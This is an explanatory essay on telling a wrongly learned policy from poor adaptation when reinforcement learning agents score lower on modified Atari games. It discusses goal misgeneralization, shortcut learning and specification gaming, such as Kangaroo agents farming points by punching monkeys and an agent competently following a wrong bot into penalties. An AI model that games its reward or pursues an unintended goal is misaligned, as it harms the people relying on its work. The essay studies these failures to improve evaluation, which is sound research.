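# Telling a wrongly learned policy from poor adaptation when an agent's score drops

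## What a lower score on a changed task can mean

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation and picks an action, and the task returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward over time. The rule it learns for picking actions from what it observes is called a policy. In most modern agents, the policy is stored in a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, and nobody can work out the rule by looking at them. Researchers therefore judge the policy by its score, usually on the task the agent trained on. When they change the task, even slightly, the score often falls a long way. The agent may have learned the wrong rule in training, or it may have learned the right one but failed to apply it to the changed task. The drop can also have more ordinary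 causes.

In the Atari version of Pong, the table-tennis video game, the agent moves one paddle up and down based on the last few frames of the screen and gains reward when it wins a point. The computer controls the other paddle by a fixed rule, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). The opponent's paddle is therefore almost always level with the ball, so an agent can play equally well by tracking the ball or by tracking the opponent's paddle and ignoring the ball.

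Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found agents doing the second of these. Their agents' decisions pass through quantities with plain names, such as the distance between two objects, and end in a decision tree that a person can follow. The Pong tree chose actions based on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the ball's position hardly mattered. The researchers found a correlation above 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more dependable sign of where the ball is.

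Training does not correct this, because reward depends on points, points depend on actions, and in ordinary Pong the two policies choose nearly the same actions. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data and still behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on what the network and training method make easiest to learn, and on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

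In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the training data hold faint traces of the difference between the two. Even a method built to find true causes can easily miss traces that faint. For *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that works out a game's rules from recorded play. It identified the ball's vertical speed correctly, but took the opponent's paddle to have the same speed. This simpler rule was wrong but fitted the vast majority of frames. One of the remedies they propose is to change the ball's speed in the game and see whether the paddle's movement changes with it.

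In a zero-shot test, an agent trained on an original task, such as ordinary Pong, plays a changed version of it, called a variant, without further training. In one Pong variant, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling toward the agent. This doesn't hurt an agent that follows the ball, but an agent that follows the opponent's paddle loses its guide when it needs one. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of screen-reading agent on this variant, and five went from winning the game to losing it. In another variant, the opponent plays normally but is invisible. Dillies and colleagues show a trained agent moving down and missing the ball in this variant, although it chooses the correct move in ordinary play.

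Hiding the opponent is the weaker of these two tests on its own, because the network was never trained on a screen with a missing paddle, and unfamiliar images can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Freezing the opponent keeps every object on the screen, and the decision tree shows what at least the easily inspected agents were responding to. Heat maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influence a network's decision, would have been misleading here. For agents trained on ordinary Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agents were playing sensibly.

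### Four causes of a drop

Pong is easy to interpret, because a player who watches the ball has no trouble with an opponent that stands still. Many other task changes are harder to interpret. Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variants of Atari games. Together with the experiments of Shah and colleagues, it provides an example of each thing that can go wrong.

1. The variant is harder: in Freeway, where the player walks a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, one variant speeds up every car.
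2. The score scale or the available points changed: in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey and earns points for punching monkeys on the way, one variant removes the monkeys, and their points go with them.
3. The agent adapts poorly: an agent that had learned to find its way around a landscape got stuck near the top of the map when the experimenters turned its view upside down.
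4. The agent learned the wrong policy: the Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle and misses the ball once the opponent stands still.

Faster cars or missing monkeys would lower even a flawless player's score. When a drop comes from added difficulty or changed points, an evaluator can look for the cause in the variant itself, without examining the agent. Poor adaptation and a wrong policy both lie in the agent, and they are much harder to tell apart because the score looks the same in either case. Blüml and colleagues raise this problem against earlier tests of game-playing agents on altered and more complex tasks. They write that the agents' lower scores do not show misalignment, because the agents might just have been bad at adapting.

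Several causes can also act at once. One variant of Bank Heist, a game in which the player robs banks and flees the police, replaces two banks with police cars and sets the reward for each robbery at 50 points. Either the added danger or the new scoring could lower the score, regardless of what the agent learned. The causes are harder to separate in Kangaroo, where punching monkeys earns more points than climbing to the joey, and trained agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Removing the monkeys removes both those points and the target of the agent's only habit, so part of the resulting drop comes from the scoring and part from the agent.

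In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote a large set of Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly, then tested agents trained on 15 of the original games in a range of variants. Scores fell in most cases, including in variants meant to be simpler. They warn that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. They ask researchers to report changes of appearance, game dynamics and reward separately, and to keep simplifications apart from harder variants. An average over all variants can show that drops are common, but not why a particular drop happened.

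### Two meanings of misalignment

The Atari researchers call the paddle-watching agent "misaligned", but people who work on AI safety often mean something else by the word.

Blüml and colleagues consider a policy misaligned when it relies on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in the original task but are not what the task is about. On this reading, the Pong agent pursues the intended goal of returning the ball and winning points, but relies on the wrong cue to do so. Current language-model agents show the same fault. *Spurious Tool Use*, a 2026 study of agents that call software tools, used training data that paired factual questions, which require a web search, with a particular piece of formatting. When the experimenters added that formatting to a mathematics question, the agent ran a web search instead of the code it needed.

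A lower score can also mean that the agent learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) study agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Their best-known agent, trained on levels with a coin at the far end, ran to the far end even when the coin was elsewhere. They name two conditions for this kind of failure. First, training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work in new situations, so the failure occurs in agents that generalize rather well. With less varied training, an agent tends to memorize sequences of moves and fail when the situation changes. Second, some other goal must correlate with the intended one during training but not later.

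Shah and colleagues describe a single agent that fails in both ways. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, so following the bot worked. When the experimenters swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in an incorrect order, the agent followed that one too. It steered around obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe the penalties. The same agent got stuck when its view was turned upside down. It could do nothing useful with the flipped view, but with the wrong bot it could still do everything it had learned to do.

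The reward in that experiment had no flaw, because the designers rewarded only the right order. In Kangaroo, however, the reward itself favours punching over rescue, so an agent that punches is maximizing the reward as specified. Shah and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, specification gaming. These cases also have a different remedy, which is to correct the reward. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agents completed the level.

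Training cannot rule out the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, for the same reason as in Pong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this precisely for goals. It compares *U*, the objective that the designers train on, with some other goal *V*. A training environment is ambiguous between *U* and *V* if, under every set of conditions that training includes, exactly the same policies are best for both. Suppose also that under some other conditions every policy that is best for *V* does very badly by *U*. Then a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that pursues *V* outside it. The result shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Real training methods favor some goals over others, and Langosco and colleagues expect them to favor goals that are simpler to represent or that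 yield reward more often along the way.

Agents can have orderly preferences outside training, which is what talk of a learned goal requires. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 combinations, and counted how often it reached each one first. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, so their choices could easily have been erratic. But giving each object a single score per agent was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs. The mazes are simple, and no choice between two unfamiliar objects counts as a mistake.

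A single failure can also involve both a shortcut and what looks like a wrong goal. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies that take a camera image and a written command. In training, the camera saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right, and at test time the views were swapped. The basic policy never completed the task it had been told to do, but it scored 0.73 on a measure of how far the robot carried out the tasks that went with that view in training. The unfamiliar camera angle could explain the failure to complete the commanded task, but a robot that was merely confused by the angle would fumble, whereas this one mostly did a different task. The policy used the camera view as a shortcut, and the resulting behaviour looks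 from the outside like the pursuit of another goal.

### Skills and goals as separate axes

Vladimir Mikulik's note *2-D Robustness* (2019) describes these failures along two dimensions: whether an agent's skills carry over to a new situation, and whether its goal does. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, how well a system keeps working outside the conditions of its training.

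| | The intended goal carries over | The intended goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Skills carry over | The agent keeps doing the task | The agent competently does something else, like following the wrong bot |
| Skills do not carry over | The agent fails at the task, like the one with the flipped view | The agent fails, and nobody can see what it would have pursued |

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a loss of skill "capability misgeneralization" and the competent pursuit of an unintended goal "goal misgeneralization". When an agent has lost its skill, an observer can't tell whether its goal is also wrong. An agent stuck against a wall, for example, doesn't show where it would go if it could move, so a wrong goal can go unnoticed until the agent's skill improves.

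Mikulik concludes from the picture that more robustness is not always good. If the system's goal is wrong, it may be better for the system to get thoroughly confused in a new situation than to stay competent. Mikulik also concedes that the usual single measure of robustness is easy to compute, as the difference between two scores, whereas nobody had an obvious way to measure the two axes separately.

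Readers of the note questioned this point in the discussion below it. Any agent that plans badly for one goal can also be described as planning perfectly for some stranger goal, so its behaviour alone doesn't determine how much of a failure comes from its skill and how much from its goal. The Pong agent has this ambiguity in practice. When its opponent doesn't move, it could be trying to return the ball and losing track of it, or it could equally be trying to stay level with the other paddle and succeeding. Delfosse and colleagues present the Pong case as "goal misalignment", in which the agent pursues a side-goal, while the later Atari work refers to shortcuts.

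One reply in that discussion is that people rarely have only a record of the agent's behaviour to go on. They can train the agent a little further, or instruct it differently, and see whether the missing skill appears. That seems right for practical purposes, and it also suggests not spending long on whether paddle-watching is a cue or a goal. Either way, the agent has learned a wrong policy, which can mean relying on a shortcut or pursuing an unintended goal. In poor adaptation, the agent follows the right cues toward the right goal but fails because its perception or skills do not carry over to the changed task.

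### Why the diagnosis matters

Ngo and colleagues explain how trying to fix a low score on a variant with a larger network, longer training or better perception can backfire. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model, *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), predicts the next state from the present state and an action. A reward model, *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ), predicts how much reward a state will bring. The agent uses the transition model to predict where each plan would lead and the reward model to judge how good that would be, then follows the plan it rates highest.

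If such an agent fails in a new situation because it predicts the effects of its actions badly, a better transition model will probably help. If its predictions are fine but its reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model makes it more effective at reaching the wrong goal, and the outcome may get worse. Their example of a wrong goal is another agent from Langosco and colleagues, which earned reward for opening boxes and trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it kept gathering them long after it had enough, and a better model of the maze would let it gather the unneeded keys faster.

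Most of the Atari agents do not have separate models of this kind. Their policies are single networks, so Ngo and colleagues offer the argument only as an analogy, to give some intuition for such cases. Pong suggests the analogy is fair. If the paddle-watching agent saw more precisely, it would follow the paddle more exactly, but this would not help once the paddle had stopped.

The two failures also differ in how much harm they can do. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach what Langosco and colleagues call "arbitrarily bad states". The sphere-visiting agent is a small example. Standing idle or moving at random would usually have earned it a total of 0 or 1, but it scored far below zero by skilfully following the wrong bot. The discussion under Mikulik's note also includes a guess that loss of skill will become less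 of a problem as systems grow, while wrong goals will become more serious. Though only a guess, this is one more reason to find out which of the two caused a bad score.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem in Pong without making the agent more capable. They removed the opponent from the list of objects the agent receives, so that it had to rely on the ball. Agents trained this way could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. The same change would not help an agent that already watches the ball but plays poorly when the screen is upside down, because that agent needs practice with unfamiliar views.

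## The argument from easier tasks, and what each explanation predicts

Atari cartridges came with several modes of each game, which researchers have used to test how well agents generalize. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained agents only on the default modes of four games. They used DQN, a method that trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring. In Freeway, where the agent scores a point each time its chicken crosses the road, it averaged about 31 points in the default mode. When they switched it, without further training, to a mode with more vehicles and faster traffic, its score fell to 0.2.

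Farebrother and colleagues point out that one simple policy, going up while avoiding cars, applies to every mode, and that DQN does not seem to have learned it. But the new mode is also much harder. A fresh network that practised only on that mode, for as long as the first agent had practised on the default, scored just 4.8. Some of the drop would probably have happened whatever the agent had learned. Blüml and colleagues respond to this problem by making the game easier instead. Their argument has six steps:

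1. When a variant is harder than the original task, a drop in score does not show whether the agent learned the wrong policy.
2. A simplification is a variant on which people who know the original task score as well as before or better.
3. A simplification therefore adds no difficulty that could explain a drop.
4. An agent that had learned the right reasons for its actions would hold its score on a simplification, as people do.
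5. Trained agents often lose much of their score on simplifications.
6. Those agents have therefore learned flawed policies.

The argument is most convincing for the frozen opponent in Pong, where an agent that starts losing must have depended on something a person doesn't need. Its weak point is the assumption that an agent with the right policy will keep its score wherever people do, since people and networks can find different things difficult.

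### The argument in numbers

A small calculation shows how much depends on that expectation. The probabilities in it are invented. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds on whether an agent has a wrong policy or the right one. An agent with a wrong policy has a 0.9 chance of a large drop on some harder variant. An agent with the right policy may still adapt poorly, and the variant is hard, so its chance of a large drop is 0.8. The evaluator sees a large drop. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the probability of a wrong policy is now

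(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

The drop gives the evaluator almost no evidence of a wrong policy. Now suppose that the variant is a simplification, and that an agent with the right policy has only a 0.2 chance of a large drop on it. The same observation then raises the probability of a wrong policy to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. An agent with a wrong policy has a 0.9 chance of a large drop in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from lowering the chance for an agent with the right policy from 0.8 to 0.2. If that chance were actually 0.5 on the simplification, the probability of a wrong policy would be only about 0.64.

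Splitting the second figure into two parts shows where it could go wrong. An agent with the right policy can fail because the variant is too hard, with probability *h*, or because the variant looks or moves in ways that its network cannot handle, with probability *u*. If the two are independent, its chance of a drop is

1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *u*).

With *h* = 0.75 and *u* = 0.2, this comes to 0.8, the figure for the harder variant. A simplification reduces *h* to roughly zero, so the result falls to about 0.2. But choosing a task that people find easy doesn't change *u*. If *u* is really 0.7, a drop on a simplification raises the probability of a wrong policy only to 0.56.

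Testing on more variants helps less than it seems to, because the results may not be independent. If they were, with *u* at 0.2, drops on two simplifications would raise the probability of a wrong policy to 0.95. But perhaps one network in five fails on every unfamiliar screen, and the other four handle all of them. An agent with the right policy would then have a 0.2 probability of failing both tests, the same as its probability of failing one. The probability of a wrong policy after two drops would be about 0.80, slightly lower than after one.

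A score that holds up is also informative if the variant disturbs the shortcut. With the figures above, such a score would lower the probability of a wrong policy to about 0.11. Slowing the ball in Pong, however, would leave the opponent's paddle as good a guide as before, so an agent that follows the paddle could pass that test.

### Easy for people, unfamiliar to a network

There is good evidence that *u* can be close to 1. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They then made four versions of the game by adding a brick-sized rectangle, a square that moved now and then, green lines, or diagonal stripes to the screen. The game played exactly as before, and they reasoned that such changes should not matter to a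 person. The agent's score fell from 302 to 3 or less in all four versions.

Gamrian and Goldberg then trained another network to redraw each decorated frame as a frame of ordinary Breakout. They fed the redrawn frames to the original agent, without training its policy any further, and it scored between 300 and 362. They had used the game score to pick the best redrawing network, which inflates these figures slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the recovery.

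This does not prove that the Breakout agent had the right policy, because the redrawn frames would also let it use any shortcut it had relied on in training. But the decorations removed almost nothing a shortcut could have depended on, so the collapse is no reason to suspect one, even though these variants would probably count as simplifications.

Blüml and colleagues report a similar case in Boxing. When they changed the colour of the player's boxer, a pixel-based agent's score fell from 99 points to −1, while the score of an agent that receives masks marking the objects fell only from 94 to 80. Delfosse and colleagues also found, in their newer collection of games, that swapping the pictures of objects without changing the gameplay was enough to make pixel-based agents fail on several games.

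People cope with such changes because of what they knew before they played. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, asked forty people to play a simple platform game, and another forty to play the same game with new textures that hid what the objects were. The second group took more than twice as long. A learning agent needed about four million actions to solve either version. In a larger game, disguising all the objects raised people's average time from 1.8 minutes to 20. These results show that how easy a task is for people depends partly on how well it fits their existing knowledge. People already know that a boxer in different shorts is still the same boxer, which a network trained on one set of colours never had to learn. The experiment doesn't measure how well a trained policy carries over, because the agent learned each version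 from scratch.

People also have an advantage during the test. Someone who meets an odd Pong opponent can notice the change and adjust within a few points, while the agent's policy stays fixed throughout a zero-shot test. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a related imbalance in language model research, where people may get instructions and practice trials before a test and the models get neither.

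Training a fresh agent on the variant measures its difficulty without involving people, and Farebrother and colleagues' results include such a test. In one mode of Space Invaders, the shields above the player's ship slide from side to side. Networks trained from scratch on this mode scored 754, slightly more than the 699 they reached on the default. An agent trained on the default scored only 259 on this mode, not far above the 193 from repeating the single best action. Added difficulty can't explain this drop, since the same method learned the mode well from scratch. But the result doesn't show whether the agent relied on a shortcut or just couldn't handle moving shields.

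Psychologists have long distinguished competence (an underlying ability) from performance (how that ability shows on a particular occasion). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failed test always means a missing competence. Its human example is a student who knows the material but is too nervous to do well in the exam. Similarly, an unfamiliar background may keep an Atari agent from showing an ability it has.

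### How far the reply about reasons goes

Blüml and colleagues argue that their simplifications isolate a failure to learn the right reasons for acting from mere poor adaptation. This is a good argument against the explanation that the score dropped because the task got harder. It is also a fairly good argument against the explanation that the variant was unfamiliar, when the objects look as they did in training and the right policy calls for the same moves. The Pong variant with a frozen opponent meets both conditions.

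Even there, *u* is not zero, because the network reads several frames at once and ordinary Pong almost never shows it an approaching ball with a motionless opponent far out of line. That combination could conceivably disrupt even a network that relied on the ball. Separate evidence from the decision tree makes this unlikely, since the tree's choices depended on the distance between the paddles. Together, the score drop and the tree make a strong case that the Pong agents learned the wrong policy, stronger than the drop would make alone.

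The reply is much weaker for the recoloured boxer. Colour doesn't affect when to punch or where to move, so an agent could have learned to punch for the right reasons and still lose track of which boxer it controls. Blüml and colleagues also list the lack of a difficulty scale among the limits of their work, so calling a variant a simplification does not show how much easier it is. The *JAXtari* paper more cautiously calls such drops a "proxy" for how well agents generalize, which seems about right. A drop on a simplification is a good reason to suspect a wrong policy and look for the cue behind it.

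### Whether one agent can have both faults

The two explanations overlap. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on data like the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from them. Under so broad a definition, nearly every drop in score on a variant would reveal a shortcut, and poor adaptation would hardly be a separate explanation.

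Geirhos and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them and so fails on a cow at the beach. The classifier does generalize, since it may also label an empty green hillside as a flock of grazing sheep. They therefore call the problem "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". In everyday terms, the classifier adapts badly to beaches because it learned a shortcut.

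An evaluator choosing a remedy needs the narrower meaning of poor adaptation, which excludes failures caused by a wrong policy. Under that meaning, the same fault cannot count as both a wrong policy and poor adaptation, though one agent can have two faults. It might follow the opponent's paddle and also play much worse when the screen changes colour. The calculation above can handle such an agent because it concerns only whether the policy is wrong, regardless of any other faults.

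Some cases are still borderline. In ordinary Boxing, colour reliably shows which boxer the agent controls, but it is irrelevant to boxing itself. An evaluator could say that the agent learned a shortcut, or that its perception failed to carry over to new colours. The choice depends on where recognizing an object ends and deciding what to do begins, and a single network has no clear boundary between the two. The choice matters little here, because varying the colours during training is a sensible remedy either way. Recording that the agent depended on colour is more useful than arguing over the label.

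### Tests that separate the explanations

An agent's path through a task can reveal much more than its score. Langosco and colleagues showed this in a small grid maze by calculating likelihoods like the invented ones in the example above. For each path, they compared two explanations, that the agent was heading for a particular square, which could be any accessible one, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. When they moved the goal, one policy still went reliably to the old position, and they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that its path came from a goal-directed agent. Another policy had memorized a single route and behaved randomly when they moved the start. The probability for its path was 0.07. Both policies fail at the task, so the score alone would not have distinguished them. Langosco and colleagues warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments,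 and that it is hard to decide beforehand how likely each possible goal is.

For larger tasks, an evaluator can run tests on which the two explanations predict different results, such as removing a cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats see colour poorly. Once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint, the rats could no longer do this.

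As with the invisible Pong opponent, though, an unfamiliar input can lower the score a lot by itself. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs. An image classifier's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%. Classifiers trained from scratch on the blanked photographs reached about 64%, so the photographs still contained most of the useful information. An evaluator who hides the opponent's paddle should therefore also hide something irrelevant of about the same size, and check whether the score drops as much.

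Putting cues in conflict avoids some of this trouble, because the agent's choice is informative as well as its score. When shown a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, standard image networks label it "elephant". Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. A merely confused agent should not show such a consistent preference.

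An agent that has the right policy and needs only a little practice should improve after brief retraining on the variant. Farebrother and colleagues' agent climbed from 259 to 618 after 10 million frames on the Space Invaders mode with sliding shields, a fifth of its original training. A fresh network reached 204 with the same amount of practice. But a quick recovery could also mean that the agent replaced a wrong policy, and a slow recovery does not prove that the original policy was wrong. When Gamrian and Goldberg retrained their Breakout agent on the version with the added rectangle, it struggled to pass 200 points while new agents regularly passed 300, even though redrawing the frames had shown that the old policy could still play.

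Redrawing the frames is one way to replace perception, which means giving the agent the variant's situation in a form it can already read. The replacement must keep the change meant to disturb the shortcut. If a network trained on ordinary Pong redrew the frozen opponent's paddle level with the ball, an agent that follows that paddle would recover too, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it hadn't learned the shortcut.

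| Test | If the agent has a wrong policy | If the agent adapts poorly | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | The score drops when the change disturbs the shortcut or separates the learned goal from the intended one | The score holds where the variant looks and moves much as before, and drops where it does not | Tasks that are easy for people can be unfamiliar to a network |
| Removal of one cue | Removing the shortcut hurts a lot, and removing the intended cue hurts little | Removing the intended cue hurts a lot, and removing the suspected shortcut hurts little | A missing object makes the input strange in itself |
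| Cues in conflict | The agent steadily follows the shortcut or pursues the other goal | The agent follows the intended cue, perhaps clumsily, or shows no steady preference | The agent may not recognize one of the cues in its new setting |
| Brief retraining | Recovery is slow, because the agent must learn a new rule | Recovery is quick, because the agent needs only practice | Retraining can replace a wrong policy, or fail to rescue a right one |
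| Replaced perception | The agent still fails | The agent recovers if perception was the problem, but not if it lacks a skill | The replacement may restore the shortcut |

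## Building an easier version of the task

To test whether an agent relies on a shortcut, an evaluator has to specify the shortcut. In Pong, the suspicion is that the agent uses the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball. A variant that tests this must break the link between those two heights while the ball is coming toward the agent. An evaluator who suspects only that the agent doesn't really understand Pong wouldn't know what to change, and a drop in score on an arbitrary variant wouldn't identify the cause.

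The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the suspected shortcut and the cue that the agent should use instead.
2. Choose a change that makes the two call for different actions.
3. Keep the goal and the controls as they were.
4. Make nothing else harder.

Stopping the opponent while the ball approaches the agent meets all these conditions. The opponent's vertical position no longer tracks the ball's, the agent still wins points by getting the ball past the opponent, and the same buttons move the same paddle. If anything, the opponent gets weaker, because it has farther to move when the ball comes back.

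Other changes are less careful and can lower the score of an agent that learned the original game correctly. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) disabled one of the player's arms in Boxing. An agent that had averaged 91 points scored 2, but people also did worse, and a boxer with only one working arm needs a new way of fighting, whatever the old one was based on. One change to Kangaroo makes a bell kill the player on contact without altering how the bell looks. A person, or an agent with exactly the right policy for ordinary Kangaroo, could walk straight into it.

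### Overwriting the game's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers have to alter a game from outside while it runs. An emulator, a program that imitates the old console, keeps the game's current state, such as the positions and colours of objects, in numbered memory cells. HackAtari writes new values into those cells. In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Writing the same value into each cell of another group makes the cars drive in columns at the same speed.

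An evaluator has to choose the cell carefully, because a game may store the same quantity twice. Delfosse and colleagues found the height of the opponent's paddle in Pong in both cell 21 and cell 50. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect, because the game never uses that value and replaces it at the next step. An evaluator who picked cell 50 would have tested every agent on ordinary Pong and concluded that the change affected none of them.

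Their program for the motionless opponent works as follows:

1. The emulator advances the game by one step.
2. The program compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier.
3. If the ball is heading for the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's position with the one it had when it hit the ball.
4. If the ball is heading for the opponent, the program leaves the paddle alone, and the opponent follows the ball by its usual rule.
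5. The program stores the new positions and starts again.

Blüml and colleagues describe a slightly different trigger. They read the cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed, *v*, which is positive when the ball is moving toward the agent. As long as it is positive, they replace the opponent's height, *y*, with its value from the step before:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ while *v*ₜ > 0.

Copying the previous value at every step holds the paddle still for the whole approach, so in an ordinary rally both programs should produce the same game. They could differ on a serve toward the agent, when the opponent has not yet hit the ball. The later rule holds the paddle where it is, while the earlier one, as described, has no new position to copy. This probably matters little for the scores, but it is a reason to publish a variant's code along with its name.

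### Rewriting the game

Memory editing can change only what the game keeps in memory, and in practice it mostly switches things off or holds them in place. It cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo, because their positions are part of the program. For JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote the games from scratch as readable code, so a researcher can move a ladder by editing its coordinates.

JAXtari lets researchers modify a game in two ways. An internal modification replaces part of the game before it starts. To remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, for example, a researcher swaps the function that controls them for one that does nothing and awards no points. A post-step modification lets the normal game run for one step and then edits the result, in this case by deleting any monkeys. This is useful for moving or hiding a single object, but the original rules have already run, so an evaluator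 should check that a deleted object had no effect during that step.

Suppose a Kangaroo agent seems to climb by walking to a remembered spot and pressing "up", without looking for the ladder. JAXtari can add a fourth ladder to each level, which ought to make the game easier. But the old ladders may well stay where they were, so the remembered spot would still work and the agent would pass. JAXtari can also mirror all the ladders left to right, so that the remembered spot no longer works. This might lengthen the walk from one ladder to the next, so the evaluator should compare the shortest routes before calling the variant a simplification. Neither change would reveal much about the usual Kangaroo agents, because they stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys.

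Editable code also makes it easy to change the reward, for example by taking away points for each punch. This is useful for training a new agent, but it doesn't change how the usual Atari agents behave in a zero-shot test, because the policy chooses actions from the screen and doesn't receive the reward as input. An agent that punches monkeys would play exactly as before and get a lower score. The drop would confirm that the agent punches, which is already visible from watching it play, but wouldn't show how well it copes with change.

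Reward changes need testing like any other code. The original Skiing gives the agent a combined score only at the end of a run, which makes learning very hard. Delfosse and colleagues publish a short replacement that reads memory cell 107, where the game counts down the gates from 32, and gives the agent 100 points whenever the number changes. The published code would also give 100 points at the start of most new runs, when the counter jumps back up to 32. One extra reward per run is unlikely to spoil training, but logging every reward would reveal this kind of mistake.

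Small differences in timing or randomness between the rewritten games and the originals can disrupt a trained policy, so Delfosse and colleagues do not expect agents from the original emulator to play in JAXtari without retraining. An evaluator who wants to explain the failure of an existing Atari agent still has to edit memory, because JAXtari requires training a new agent and the results apply to that agent. The new agents do seem to learn the same bad habits, including the ones in Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

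### What each kind of change can expose

Most of the available changes fall into five groups. Each group can expose a particular kind of shortcut, but it can also make an agent fail for other reasons.

| Change | Example | Shortcut it can expose | Other fault it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | Red paddle and ball in Breakout | Choosing actions by an object's exact shade | The network loses track of an object it needs |
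| Removing hazards | Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts | Timing moves by the hazards, or living off the points they bring | The points disappear, along with much of the familiar screen |
| Freezing moving objects | Motionless opponent in Pong | Following another object's movement, or a memorized rhythm | The agent waits for a movement that never comes |
| Shifting positions | Shields in Space Invaders moved by a few pixels | Acting from a remembered spot | The network's perception depends on exact pixel positions |
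| Changing the layout | A different maze in Ms. Pac-Man | Repeating a memorized route | The agent cannot plan a new route, or the new layout is harder |

Two recolourings of the same game can have very different effects. Blüml and colleagues tested an agent trained with PPO, a common method that improves a policy in small steps. It scored 391 on ordinary Breakout and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. The agent can play without attending to the colour of the bricks, but it has to find the ball. As with the recoloured boxer, it may have lost track of an object it needs.

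Colour changes also need to be checked in the frames the agent receives. The standard set-up converts each frame to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels before passing it to the network. Two colours that look quite different to a person can become nearly the same grey, in which case the test changes almost nothing. Recolouring can also change too much. The colours available for Breakout's paddle and ball include black, which is also the background colour, so choosing it would hide them from both people and agents.

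In Space Invaders, Blüml and colleagues made a much smaller change, moving the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels, which people often fail to notice. The PPO agent scored 1,406 on the ordinary game, 1,533 with the smaller shift and 1,158 with the larger one. The DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 with the smaller shift and 475 with the larger. A three-pixel shift hardly changes where it is safe to stand, so the DQN agent must depend on something very exact. It might have memorized where to stand and shoot, or its network might process slightly displaced shields as something else. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but a recording of where the agent stands in each version would help.

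A new maze is a weaker test than any of these because it is not necessarily easier. Delfosse and colleagues concluded, plausibly, from the drop in Ms. Pac-Man that the agents follow a remembered pattern and have not learned to navigate. But even a player with the right goal and cues has to work out a new route, and people's scores also fell in the later study. A layout change fits the procedure better when the new layout is plainly simpler, with shorter paths or fewer dead ends.

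### When the change takes away the points

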